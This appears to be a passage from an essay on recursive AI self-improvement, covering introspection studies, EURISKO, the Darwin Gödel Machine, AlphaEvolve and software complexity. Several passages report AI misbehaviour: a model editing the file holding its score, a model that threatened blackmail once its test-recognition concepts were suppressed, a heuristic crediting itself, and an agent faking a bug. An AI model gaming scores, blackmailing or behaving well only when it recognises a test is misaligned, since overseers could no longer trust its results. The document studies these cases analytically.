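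The privileged access hypothesis holds that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports it. Researchers gave one model an explanation of another's behaviour and measured how much this helped it predict what the other would do. Models' explanations of themselves helped more than explanations from outside models, even stronger ones. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a finding that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, than at predicting other models'.

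*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that the advantage may not involve introspection, because a model automatically works in its own internal format while a different model has to translate. The explanation matters for psychology but not much for redesign, since an AI that is unusually good at explaining near-copies of itself has a useful tool whatever the reason.

Other experiments test whether models can report their internal states. Simply asking them isn't enough, because their training data is full of people describing their thoughts, and models can imitate such descriptions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by planting a known state in the model. He recorded a Claude model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activity for other words. The resulting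 list of numbers, or vector, represented the concept of dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the vector to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to say yes and name the concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it might have worked out the answer from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the concept was injected at the best place and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming more agreeable. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but then remarked that the ocean was calm. Lindsey wrote that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

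How often models detect an injection depends partly on how researchers ask. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when researchers simply asked, an injection raised the probability that the model answered yes only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they also explained how a model might detect an injection, its sensitivity rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Google's open model Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Some features respond to the injection and suppress others that would otherwise make the model say no. The researchers suspected that training the model to refuse requests had also taught it to deny having thoughts, so they removed the internal direction responsible for refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model both noticed the injection and named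 the right concept in only 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. In a separate experiment, the researchers used ordinary training to find a single vector that raised detection by 75 percentage points without more false alarms when added to the model, so training did at least as well here as the edit based on a theory.

Even a model that passed all these tests would detect only that some concept was unusually active. Working out which weights to change to improve its reasoning would require much more information.

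### A partial view inside Claude

The research behind Anthropic's announcement went further. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that Claude is ready to talk about, whether or not it mentions them. A network processes text in a series of layers, and each passes a vector to the next. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the vector would affect the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gave them a table of numbers, J. The model already has another table, W, that turns the final layer's vector into a score for every word it knows. Apart from a rescaling step, their method applies both tables to the vector h from an earlier layer:

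word scores = W × J × h

The highest-scoring words are those that activity in that layer generally makes the model more likely to say. For example, when Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" was among them, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

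They also asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. When they used the patterns their method had found, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split the model's representation of each concept into the part their method could read and the remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

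Claude can report on only a small part of what happens inside it. When researchers removed that part, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. In another test, they replaced the model's internal concept of "Spanish" with "French" while it read a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. A model therefore could not learn how it writes Spanish by consulting the concepts it can report.

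Researchers can also identify a concept without knowing how the model arrived at it. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, made this point in the external commentary after replicating the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He expected the method to reveal the variables a model uses but little about how it computes them. Dehaene and Naccache mentioned earlier work in which a model's account of how it did addition bore little resemblance to its actual method.

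The method also finds only concepts that a single item in the model's vocabulary can name. It doesn't show how those concepts relate to each other, and it sometimes returns words that no one can interpret. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what determines which concepts enter the reportable part.

Some of the structure may be tidier than Hanson's comparison with a city suggests. Nanda thought it would be efficient for a model to represent a widely used concept in one consistent way that many parts of the network could share, much as good programmers give their code clear interfaces. Anthropic's researchers found some evidence of this when they replaced a model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China", and its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to those for China. But the rest of the network could still be messy even if its shared concepts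 are tidy.

People can improve an AI that they only partly understand. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with concepts it could talk about, then training it to talk differently should change how it thinks. They took ten thousand partly finished tasks, added a request to reflect, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to respond with reflections based on ethical principles, but didn't train its behaviour in the tasks themselves. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and then faked one. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers suppressed the ethical concepts that training had added, the score rose to 0.22, so the method seems to have worked for the reason they expected.

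This is a modest example of deliberate redesign. The researchers used their understanding to choose what to train on, and gradient descent found the weights. However, the model became more honest but not more capable, and an intelligence explosion requires greater capability.

### The cost of not understanding

A developer who doesn't understand a model has to try more changes to find one that works. Suppose that one in 20 plausible changes to the training code helps, so a developer who picks at random needs 20 trials on average to find one. If a better understanding of the model raised the odds to one in five, the average would fall to five trials. If each trial took a week and they ran one after another, the search would take five weeks on average instead of 20. Understanding could therefore speed up an intelligence explosion without being necessary for one. Running the trials at the same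 time would save weeks, but the developer would still have to pay for the computing used by the extra trials.

The developer also gets less warning of side effects, because a search can damage anything it doesn't measure while improving what it does. Sometimes the measurement itself is misleading. Anthropic describes a pre-release test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. A developer who selected models by their scores alone would have judged this model a success.

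In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never attempted blackmail. But the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared among its internal concepts as it read, and when researchers suppressed such concepts, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test, and the developer could not have learned this from the test results. Looking inside a model won't catch every such problem either, since well-practised behaviour can bypass the concepts that Gurnee and colleagues' method reads. In a fast series of improvements, a developer might discover a fault like this only after using the model to build its successor.

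## Programs that have improved their own software

### A compiler that compiles itself

Chiang's essay describes a program that improves itself once and then stops. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run, and an optimising compiler arranges those instructions so that the program runs faster. Suppose someone writes a new optimising compiler but must translate it with a crude old one. The new compiler will produce fast programs but run slowly itself, because the old one translated it. If it then compiles its own source code, the result produces fast programs and also runs fast. Compiling the source code again with that version produces an identical copy.

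An optimising compiler that repeatedly compiles itself stops improving because its optimisation methods are all in its source code, which stays the same in every round. It makes a program faster without changing what the program does, so it can't give itself a better method.

Yudkowsky discussed the same example in a 2008 post, *recursion magic*, and found a partial exception. A compiler might have more possible optimisations to search through than time allows, in which case a faster version would get through more of them. Suppose the first round makes it 20% faster, and its gain is always proportional to how much searching it does. The second round brings the total gain to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and later rounds creep towards 25%:

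0.20 + 0.20² + 0.20³ + … = 0.20 / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25

In Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy, k is 0.2, because each gain leads to another one-fifth as large. On the same assumptions, the gains would continue without limit only if the compiler doubled its speed in the first round.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, reserved the word "recursive" for software whose new versions are better than the original at improving their successors. By this standard, a system improves itself recursively if it invents a faster kind of memory, but not if it buys more memory. He knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement in 2015.

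### EURISKO

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, could change its own methods as well as its speed. It grew out of AM, a program from 1976 that explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb about which ideas were worth pursuing. Lenat and Brown explained in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM's main limitation was apparently that it couldn't find powerful new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Lenat therefore made heuristics a subject for EURISKO to explore. Its heuristics could edit other heuristics, including the ones that did the editing. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes".

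Lenat (1983) reported EURISKO's results in eight fields, including the design of three-dimensional computer chips and the discovery of heuristics that help to discover heuristics. The most famous result came from a tournament of Traveller, a science fiction war game, in which players designed fleets of spaceships. EURISKO ran simulated battles between its designs overnight, and each morning Lenat removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. EURISKO's fleet won the tournament in 1981, and another of its fleets won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

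The simulated battles were a reliable test of the fleets, but the program's method for rating heuristics was easier to exploit. It gave credit to any heuristic listed as the creator of other useful ones, and one heuristic entered its own name as their creator. The program then used that heuristic more often but became no better as a result.

EURISKO eventually ran out of useful changes, and Lenat couldn't get it going again. Yudkowsky thought this was because its edits were either blind or produced by simple rules, so it searched a huge space of possible heuristics very inefficiently. Lenat attributed it to the language in which the program stored its ideas. AM kept mathematical concepts as short pieces of Lisp, a programming language with roots in mathematics, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics took much more code, and a small change usually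 broke them. Much of the work on EURISKO went into designing a language in which edited heuristics still made sense.

Haase (1987) concluded in *Discovery Systems* that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its representations and their meaning. If so, EURISKO's early gains did help produce later ones, but only while the language people had designed for it suited what it was discovering. Large language models have eased this particular problem, because they have learned from a vast amount of working code and most of their edits at least make sense.

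Most of what people know about EURISKO comes from Lenat, who kept the program private. White_Flame describes finding the code in 2023 in a public archive of Stanford files (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*). A version published by seveno4 (*EURISKO*) now runs on Medley Interlisp, so others can test how much the program did by itself.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Programs like EURISKO stalled so often that some researchers came to see the idea of unlimited self-improvement as mistaken in principle and called it the bootstrap fallacy. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, agreed that many programs had stalled but asked whether every possible program must. He used "universality" for a level of ability at which a program could improve itself without limit. Universality is separate from speed. He estimated that human-level software on hardware a thousand times faster could read a book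 in a second, but it might still never be able to learn some things.

One argument against universality is that chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimp-level AI. People also learn fastest in childhood and then level off, and none has ever entered a runaway cycle of self-improvement. The history of AI seemed to support the same conclusion. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area their designers had chosen, and more general programs "learned" only when someone programmed them. A theoretical argument is that any learner must favour some explanations over others, and a stronger bias lets it learn faster but restricts what it can learn. A learner fast enough to be useful would therefore have limited scope.

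On the other side, Hall cited Ray Solomonoff's theoretical method of prediction, which can find any regularity in a sequence of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations. Evolution also searches by making changes and building on the results, and it did not stop at single-celled life. Hall suspected that humans had crossed a threshold to a general ability to learn, because they have achieved such different things from chimpanzees despite having similar genes.

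He found the scientific community the most convincing example. A scientist has a limited memory, may become set in their ways, and eventually dies, but science keeps replacing its assumptions and has no obvious limit. This also answers the argument about bias, since a community contains people with many different biases and can keep whichever suits the problem. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines.

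Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement was possible but would start slowly. He thought a single AI of average human ability would get a lot of work done but that self-improvement would take many AIs at the level of research scientists. He expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That prediction has held up poorly, since programming was among the first skilled jobs that AI systems did well. Companies can also copy a capable AI far faster than a university can train a scientist. His example of science doesn't show that a program could improve itself in isolation, because scientists keep getting new information from experiments.

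### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests, and EURISKO's simple rules with a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a coding agent that consisted of a language model and a simple scaffold with two tools, one to run commands and one to view and edit files. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. Each round has four steps:

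1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it enters the archive and gets a longer test.

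Weak agents stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The researchers then tested the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark those agents had not evolved on.

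| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, for the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, for the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks the system had used to select it, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, so some of its apparent improvement was probably luck or overfitting to those tasks. The transfer results show that much of the rest was real, although the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

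The changes were sensible but ordinary. The agents learned to view a file by line number and to replace specific text without rewriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, and they considered earlier attempts when making new ones.

Two control experiments tested whether the design mattered. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never improved their successors. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the second, the system kept only the latest working agent, and a bad change made later progress harder. The full system beat both controls on both benchmarks. The first control is the best evidence here that one gain helped produce the next, since it used the same language model as the full system, but only the full system let improved agents do the editing. However, Zhang and colleagues compared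 how far the two versions got, and did not show that improvements came faster as the agents got better.

The language model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents never changed. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and ended with an agent about as good as the best human-designed open-source one, though worse than the best private ones. Replacing the model could achieve more. In September 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 77.2% on the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a scaffold with just two tools.

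Other systems can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two of these, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, because the agent that codes best may not produce the best descendants.

Agents can also be poor judges of what would help them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a test of "skills", which are written procedures with code that an agent can load when needed. Skills written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference.

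### AlphaEvolve and the size of the total gain

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs other than its own. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of candidate programs. Language models make altered copies of the better ones, an evaluator scores each copy, and the cycle repeats. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program to start from and, usually, the evaluator. This can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining what they asked AlphaEvolve to do, because they often discovered what they had left out only when they saw its results.

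*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that Google has used the system on its own infrastructure, including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and code that a compiler had already produced. So a program that uses different methods can improve on a compiler's output even after the compiler has done all it can.

According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel by 23%. A kernel is a small program that performs one heavily used calculation on a chip, in this case a large matrix multiplication used to train Gemini, the family of models on which AlphaEvolve itself runs. The total training time fell by 1%. The gap between these figures follows from Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing. If a part of a job takes up a share f of the total time, and that part becomes s times as fast, then:

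new total time ÷ old total time = (1 − f) + f ÷ s

The reported figures imply that the kernel took up roughly 5% of training time. With f = 0.05 and s = 1.23, the new training time is about 99% of the old one. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%, because the other calculations would take as long as before.

The gain feeds back into AlphaEvolve, but only weakly. If training a new Gemini model takes 100 days, the faster kernel lets it finish a day sooner, but the new model is no more intelligent unless Google uses that day for more training. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this kind of loss. Only part of a gain may survive the steps between an improvement and a better successor, and those steps take time. Even a highly automated process may contribute little if its results never reach the next system.

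AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. A company whose capacity doubled every year would add as much in about four days. Neither gain by itself looks like the start of an intelligence explosion, but many small gains could still matter. Fifty separate improvements that each cut training time by 1% would together cut it by about 40%. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve reduced the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks to days. That speedup may matter more than the gain from this one kernel if engineers keep finding new uses for AlphaEvolve.

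### Experiments on training code

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, which has a coding agent work on the code that trains a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise undoes it. The agent isn't supposed to change the code that prepares the data and calculates the score, and a person writes its general instructions.

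Karpathy left an agent running for about two days on nanochat, a small chatbot project that he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that helped. These also helped when he tested them on a model with twice as many layers. That check matters because an agent that makes hundreds of attempts at one test will probably find some changes that help only on that test. Together, the changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%.

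The search improved the training code, though only about one change in 35 worked. But a commercial model ran the experiments, and it stayed the same throughout. The improved nanochat was much too weak to take over the research, so the gain didn't help produce the next one. If a company used the same method to train its agent's successor, the gains could help produce further gains, though a useful trial on a frontier model may take far longer than five minutes.

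Anthropic tests its models on a similar task, in which a model receives code that trains a small language model and tries to make the code run as fast as possible. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. It estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic chose the test and reported the results itself.

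The rise from 3 to 52 shows that Claude became much better at this kind of work within a year, but the difference in time saved is less dramatic. A job that originally took an hour would take 20 minutes after a 3-fold speed-up and just over a minute after a 52-fold one, so the first speed-up already saved two thirds of the time. The result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster, because the starting code left plenty of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already spent years optimising the code that trains frontier models. The test measures an ability that could help build the next Claude, but not how much it actually helps.

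### Systems that retrain a model

Other systems change a model's weights, which the Darwin Gödel Machine did not change. STaR is one of the oldest of these methods for language models. The model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the system keeps the attempts whose answers match the known correct ones. It then trains the model on those attempts and repeats the process with the improved model, using the same training procedure each time. Each gain can help produce the next, because a better model solves harder problems and so produces better training data.

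In a related method, a self-rewarding model also scores its own answers, so its judgement can improve along with its answers. But the model may learn to write answers that it scores more highly but that are no better. Training can also fail when the scoring is reliable. Chen and colleagues describe experiments on code in which a model's success rate rose and then collapsed during the same training run, sometimes almost to zero, although each program was checked with real tests.

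A system called A-Evolve-Training does more of the researcher's job. Chen and colleagues report that it ran the whole post-training process for a model with 30 billion weights. (Post-training is the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text.) Over several weeks and four rounds, the system proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and selected what to keep, with no person involved. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

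During the run, the system detected that some candidates were setting records on its internal test without doing better on the external one. It began to treat such records as evidence against a candidate. EURISKO had needed Lenat to catch errors of this sort. But people still chose the goal of A-Evolve-Training and the range of changes it could consider. The leaderboard score doesn't measure whether the improved model would be better than the old one at running the next round of research.

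### How many loops run without people

Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers by who approves each improvement to the system. In some systems, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic test judges the changes, and a person checks the outcome and decides whether to use it. In a closed loop, the system generates, tests and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all of the papers describe systems that improve against a fixed outside test while people supervise the results. Closed loops are rare in every category, and rarest in the automation of AI research. Chen and colleagues consider a closed loop most consequential when the system also rewrites its own definition of "better".

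Only 139 of the papers, about 11%, are about automating research. Many more are about improving a model's answers or its training, where a mathematical check or a working program can often show whether a change helped. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best where such reliable checks exist. Similarly, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of the self-improving systems it surveyed rely on a target that a machine can check. It also argues that a fixed test limits how far a system can improve, because the system's remaining faults build up where the test can't detect them. One response is to improve the test as well, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does by evolving its tests alongside its agents. However, an error in the new tests could then misdirect every later generation.

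These surveys describe a very young field. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) found 173 papers that mention recursive self-improvement or a close variant in their title or abstract, 106 of which had appeared since the start of September 2026. Published papers may miss the most advanced systems, since outsiders know only what AI companies choose to disclose about their internal research. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that recursively self-improving systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

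## How the complexity of large software slows change

Programs that improve software have so far worked mostly on small pieces of code that can be tested quickly. Karpathy's agent edited a small chatbot project, for example, and AlphaEvolve sped up a single kernel. All the software a frontier company uses to prepare data, train models and serve them to customers is much larger, and large programs are disproportionately hard to change. If an AI's software grows more complicated with every improvement, each improvement could take longer than the last, even for a very capable designer.

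### Why large programs resist change

Much of the difficulty comes from interactions between parts. A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and a program with 1,000 parts has almost 500,000. Most of these pairs don't interact, but a programmer who changes one part has to find out which others depend on it. In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) explained why this is worse in software than in other kinds of engineering. A bigger building mostly repeats the same elements, but programmers turn similar pieces of code into one shared routine, so a bigger program has more different parts. Brooks thought a program's complexity grew much faster than its size.

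Old decisions also constrain new ones, because a program has to fit the file formats, laws, machines and other programs around it. To save memory, programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored a year as two digits. Changing one of these years to four digits is easy, but before 2000 companies had to find every place where their programs read, compared or stored a date, and every outside program that exchanged dates with them. Brooks regarded much of this complexity as arbitrary, and pointed out that redesigning a single program cannot remove it.

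Larger programs also need more testing. A program with 30 settings that can each be on or off has more than a billion combinations, and testing each for one second would take 34 years. Developers test a small sample and accept that a change may break a combination nobody tried. They also have to repeat old tests after each change, since a new feature can break an existing one.

Programmers usually manage this complexity by dividing a program into modules that interact only through narrow, fixed interfaces. They can then rewrite the inside of one module without reading the rest of the program. This works less well when a change crosses an interface, because by then many other modules rely on that interface.

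These problems mostly don't affect an AI's weights. Nobody edits them part by part, and a larger network doesn't need proportionally longer training code, so a developer can make a model far more complicated without making its code much harder to change. Brooks made a similar point about living things, which he thought could be so intricate because they are "grown, not built". He advised programmers to start with a bare program that runs and add to it bit by bit. Complexity is therefore mainly a problem for the code around the weights, which an AI also has to change to train or run its successor differently.

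### Brooks and the silver bullet

Brooks divided the difficulty of software into accidental difficulty, which comes from tools such as awkward programming languages or slow machines, and essential difficulty, which comes from the problem itself. In a payroll program, translating the code into processor instructions is an accidental difficulty that compilers now handle. Working out what the tax rules require in every case is an essential difficulty, and it is just as hard in any programming language.

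He predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. Programmers wanted a silver bullet, he wrote, and there wasn't one. His argument rests on simple arithmetic. The time a task takes is the sum, over all its components, of how often each one occurs and how long it takes:

time of task = Σ (frequency × time)

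Removing all the accidental work makes a task ten times faster if that work takes up nine tenths of the total, but only twice as fast if it takes up half. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time in 1986, because earlier inventions had removed the worst accidental difficulties. High-level languages alone had made programmers at least five times as productive, by most observers' estimates, but no later language could repeat that gain.

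Brooks's prediction held up well over the decade it covered. According to lecture slides from Brooklyn College, he later argued that he had, if anything, been too optimistic, since hardware had improved about a hundredfold for its price in ten years and software had not. The slides also summarise objections from the computer scientist David Harel, who thought that Brooks had separated essence from accident too sharply, judged each proposed remedy in isolation and looked only ten years ahead. The objection about judging remedies in isolation matters for an intelligence explosion because three separate inventions that each doubled productivity would together raise it eightfold. Brooks himself expected that steady work on many innovations could raise productivity tenfold.

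Brooks's reasons for dismissing AI have held up less well. He was thinking of speech recognition, image recognition and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. He saw little use for the first two because, in building software, deciding what to say is much harder than saying it. He thought expert systems might at best pass the wisdom of the best programmers on to inexperienced ones. Language models can also propose designs, identify problems in a specification and write tests, so they help with the essential part of the work, deciding what to say, as well as the accidental part, saying it. Brooks's arithmetic still applies, but it no longer sets a fixed limit on what a programming tool can do.

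But essential complexity remains when an AI takes over the design. Brooks thought that customers couldn't specify a modern program completely and correctly until they had tried some versions of it. AI researchers have a harder version of the same problem. They can only find out which training code produces a more intelligent model by training candidate models.

### How well the laws of software growth have held up

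In the late 1960s, the software researcher Manny Lehman began studying how large programs change over their lifetimes. His observations became eight laws of software evolution. *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues, 2013) tested these laws on a widely used open-source library. The laws cover only what Lehman called E-type programs, which support some human activity or model part of the world and have to change as it changes. They exclude S-type programs, which have a fixed specification and don't need to change once they meet it.

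A review by Herraiz et al. (2013) lists nine studies that tested the laws on open-source software. Some tested only a few of the laws, and several found partial support.

| Law | What it claims | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | A program becomes less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it | All nine supported it |
| Increasing complexity | Complexity grows, and makes further change harder, unless people work to reduce it | One supported it; eight contradicted it at least partly |
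| Self-regulation | Feedback regulates how the program evolves | Three supported it at least partly; five contradicted it |
| Organisational stability | The team's rate of work stays roughly constant | Two supported it; seven contradicted it at least partly |
| Conservation of familiarity | The need to stay familiar with the program limits its growth | Most contradicted it |
| Continuing growth | A program must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users | All nine supported it |
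| Declining quality | Quality appears to fall unless people keep adapting the program | One supported it; three contradicted it |
| Feedback system | Feedback at many levels drives the whole process | One partly supported it; one contradicted it |

The two laws that held up everywhere are the least relevant to an intelligence explosion, since they only require that useful programs keep changing and growing. The law of increasing complexity would matter much more, but it held up poorly. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the average complexity of a function went down over time. This is weaker evidence against the law than it seems, because the developers had added many small functions, which lower the average even if the complicated ones stay as they were. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) reports a better counterexample. The developers of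 the Mozilla web browser redesigned it so that its parts depended less on each other, and these dependencies stayed low afterwards even though the browser kept growing.

The law is hard to refute because it exempts programs whose developers work to keep complexity down. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues had this problem when they studied the glibc library. Its typical file stopped getting longer in about 1998, while the whole library kept growing until about 2005. Either the law had failed or the developers had been tidying up, and the researchers couldn't tell which without checking each change. In any case, the core team had six people or fewer for most of the period and kept the library growing steadily for years, so any tidying took no more work than a small team could manage.

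Early versions of the laws also predicted smooth growth that slows as a program gets bigger. Linux's growth instead accelerated for years before becoming steady. Herraiz et al. describe a sample of 8,621 projects in which about 40% grew at an accelerating rate, and these tended to be large and have many contributors. Growth is not smooth either. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) measured the entropy of open-source code, which is roughly how much information it contains. In some stretches of 50 changes, entropy doubled and then fell by 10 to 50%, while in some stretches of 200 changes it hardly moved.

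Lehman objected to some of these studies because they counted lines of code, whereas he had counted modules and releases. A more basic problem is that developers can make a program longer by adding new parts and leaving the old ones alone, so a program can grow quickly and still be very hard to redesign. The studies do cast doubt on the idea that complexity brings development of all large software to a halt, but they provide much less evidence about how long a deep change takes.

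Wirth's law holds that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. The Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth published it in 1995, partly as a joke, and credited it to his colleague Martin Reiser. He blamed customers who can't distinguish essential features from ones that are nice to have, which lets developers use up each gain in hardware on extras. Taken literally, the law is false, since a new computer does most demanding calculations far faster than an old one. It describes some everyday applications well because their developers have little reason to economise. AI companies have a strong reason to economise because computing is one of their largest costs, and the gains on nanochat and on Gemini's kernel show that their software can get faster on the same hardware.

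In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft engineer who writes about the long-term future, used both Brooks and Wirth to argue for a slow takeoff. He thought they made it less plausible that an AI could quickly become superintelligent through a few key insights. He added that start-ups can often innovate faster than big companies because they have less old software to work around. An AI could try radical changes in something like its own start-ups, though it would still need time to prove the new designs and move the old systems over to them. Tomasik's argument is fair against an explosion that depends on one or two brilliant ideas, but it is weaker against one made up of thousands of modest improvements.

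### Faster hardware as a way round the problem

The futurist Anders Sandberg came back from a workshop on intelligence explosions struck by how confident people were about the speed of self-improvement, in both directions. He asked an email list what would most limit it, and suggested seven possibilities:

- economic growth
- the availability of investment
- the gathering of information through experiments
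- software complexity
- the supply of hardware
- bandwidth
- delays from the speed of light

Software complexity therefore had six rivals from the start. (It is also distinct from the complexity brake, a claim about how science slows down as it becomes more specialised.)

Loosemore and Goertzel went through the list in 2011 and rejected every item. They had two replies on software complexity. The first was that an AI that understood its software as well as a person does could improve it further than people had, because it could connect directly to programming tools, such as interpreters and systems that check proofs about code. The second was the fallback to hardware a thousand times faster.

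The reply about tools was a good prediction. Coding agents now run compilers and tests, read the error messages and try again within seconds. Human programmers use the same tools much more slowly. But these tools help most where they can detect mistakes automatically, and a proof checker can't detect that the specification was the wrong one.

The fallback to faster hardware is weaker. Loosemore and Goertzel based their thousandfold speed-up on a brain-like AI whose components would run at the speed of silicon, whereas neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond. Today's AI systems already run on silicon, so they have had that gain. Specialised chips might still run a model several times faster, but another factor of a thousand would take a lot of hardware research. Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledged in the same article that the AI would need a hardware laboratory for this and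 that some of its experiments might be slow. The hardware research may therefore take longer than solving the software problem it was meant to avoid.

Faster hardware would speed up an AI's programming more than a human's, because the AI's thinking also runs on the machine. Brooks had argued that a machine ten times faster would barely help a human programmer, who spends most of the day thinking. Tomasik considered speed, together with the ease of copying, perhaps the best argument for a rapid takeoff. A human-level AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person could do the work of 10,000 engineers, if the work scaled perfectly. He also cited Hanson's reply that faster minds might give a single jump in output without raising the growth rate afterwards.

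Chiang's example of an average programmer effectively locked away for a century is a good test of what speed can do by itself. Suppose the programmer had a 2% chance each year of finding the idea that would make an AI more intelligent. The chance of finding it within a century would be about 87%, so speed would be nearly as good as talent. But if the idea were beyond the programmer's ability, or depended on the results of an experiment that nobody had run, the chance would stay at zero no matter how long the programmer worked.

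At a thousand lines a day, a century of programming would also leave one person with 36.5 million lines to maintain, so repairs would probably take up more and more of the later decades. But Chiang chose an average programmer, while Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind an AI that could compete with the best human minds, and an outstanding researcher seems much more likely to make a breakthrough in a century of work. The example shows that speed isn't always enough, but not that it would be too little for an AI that was already good at research.

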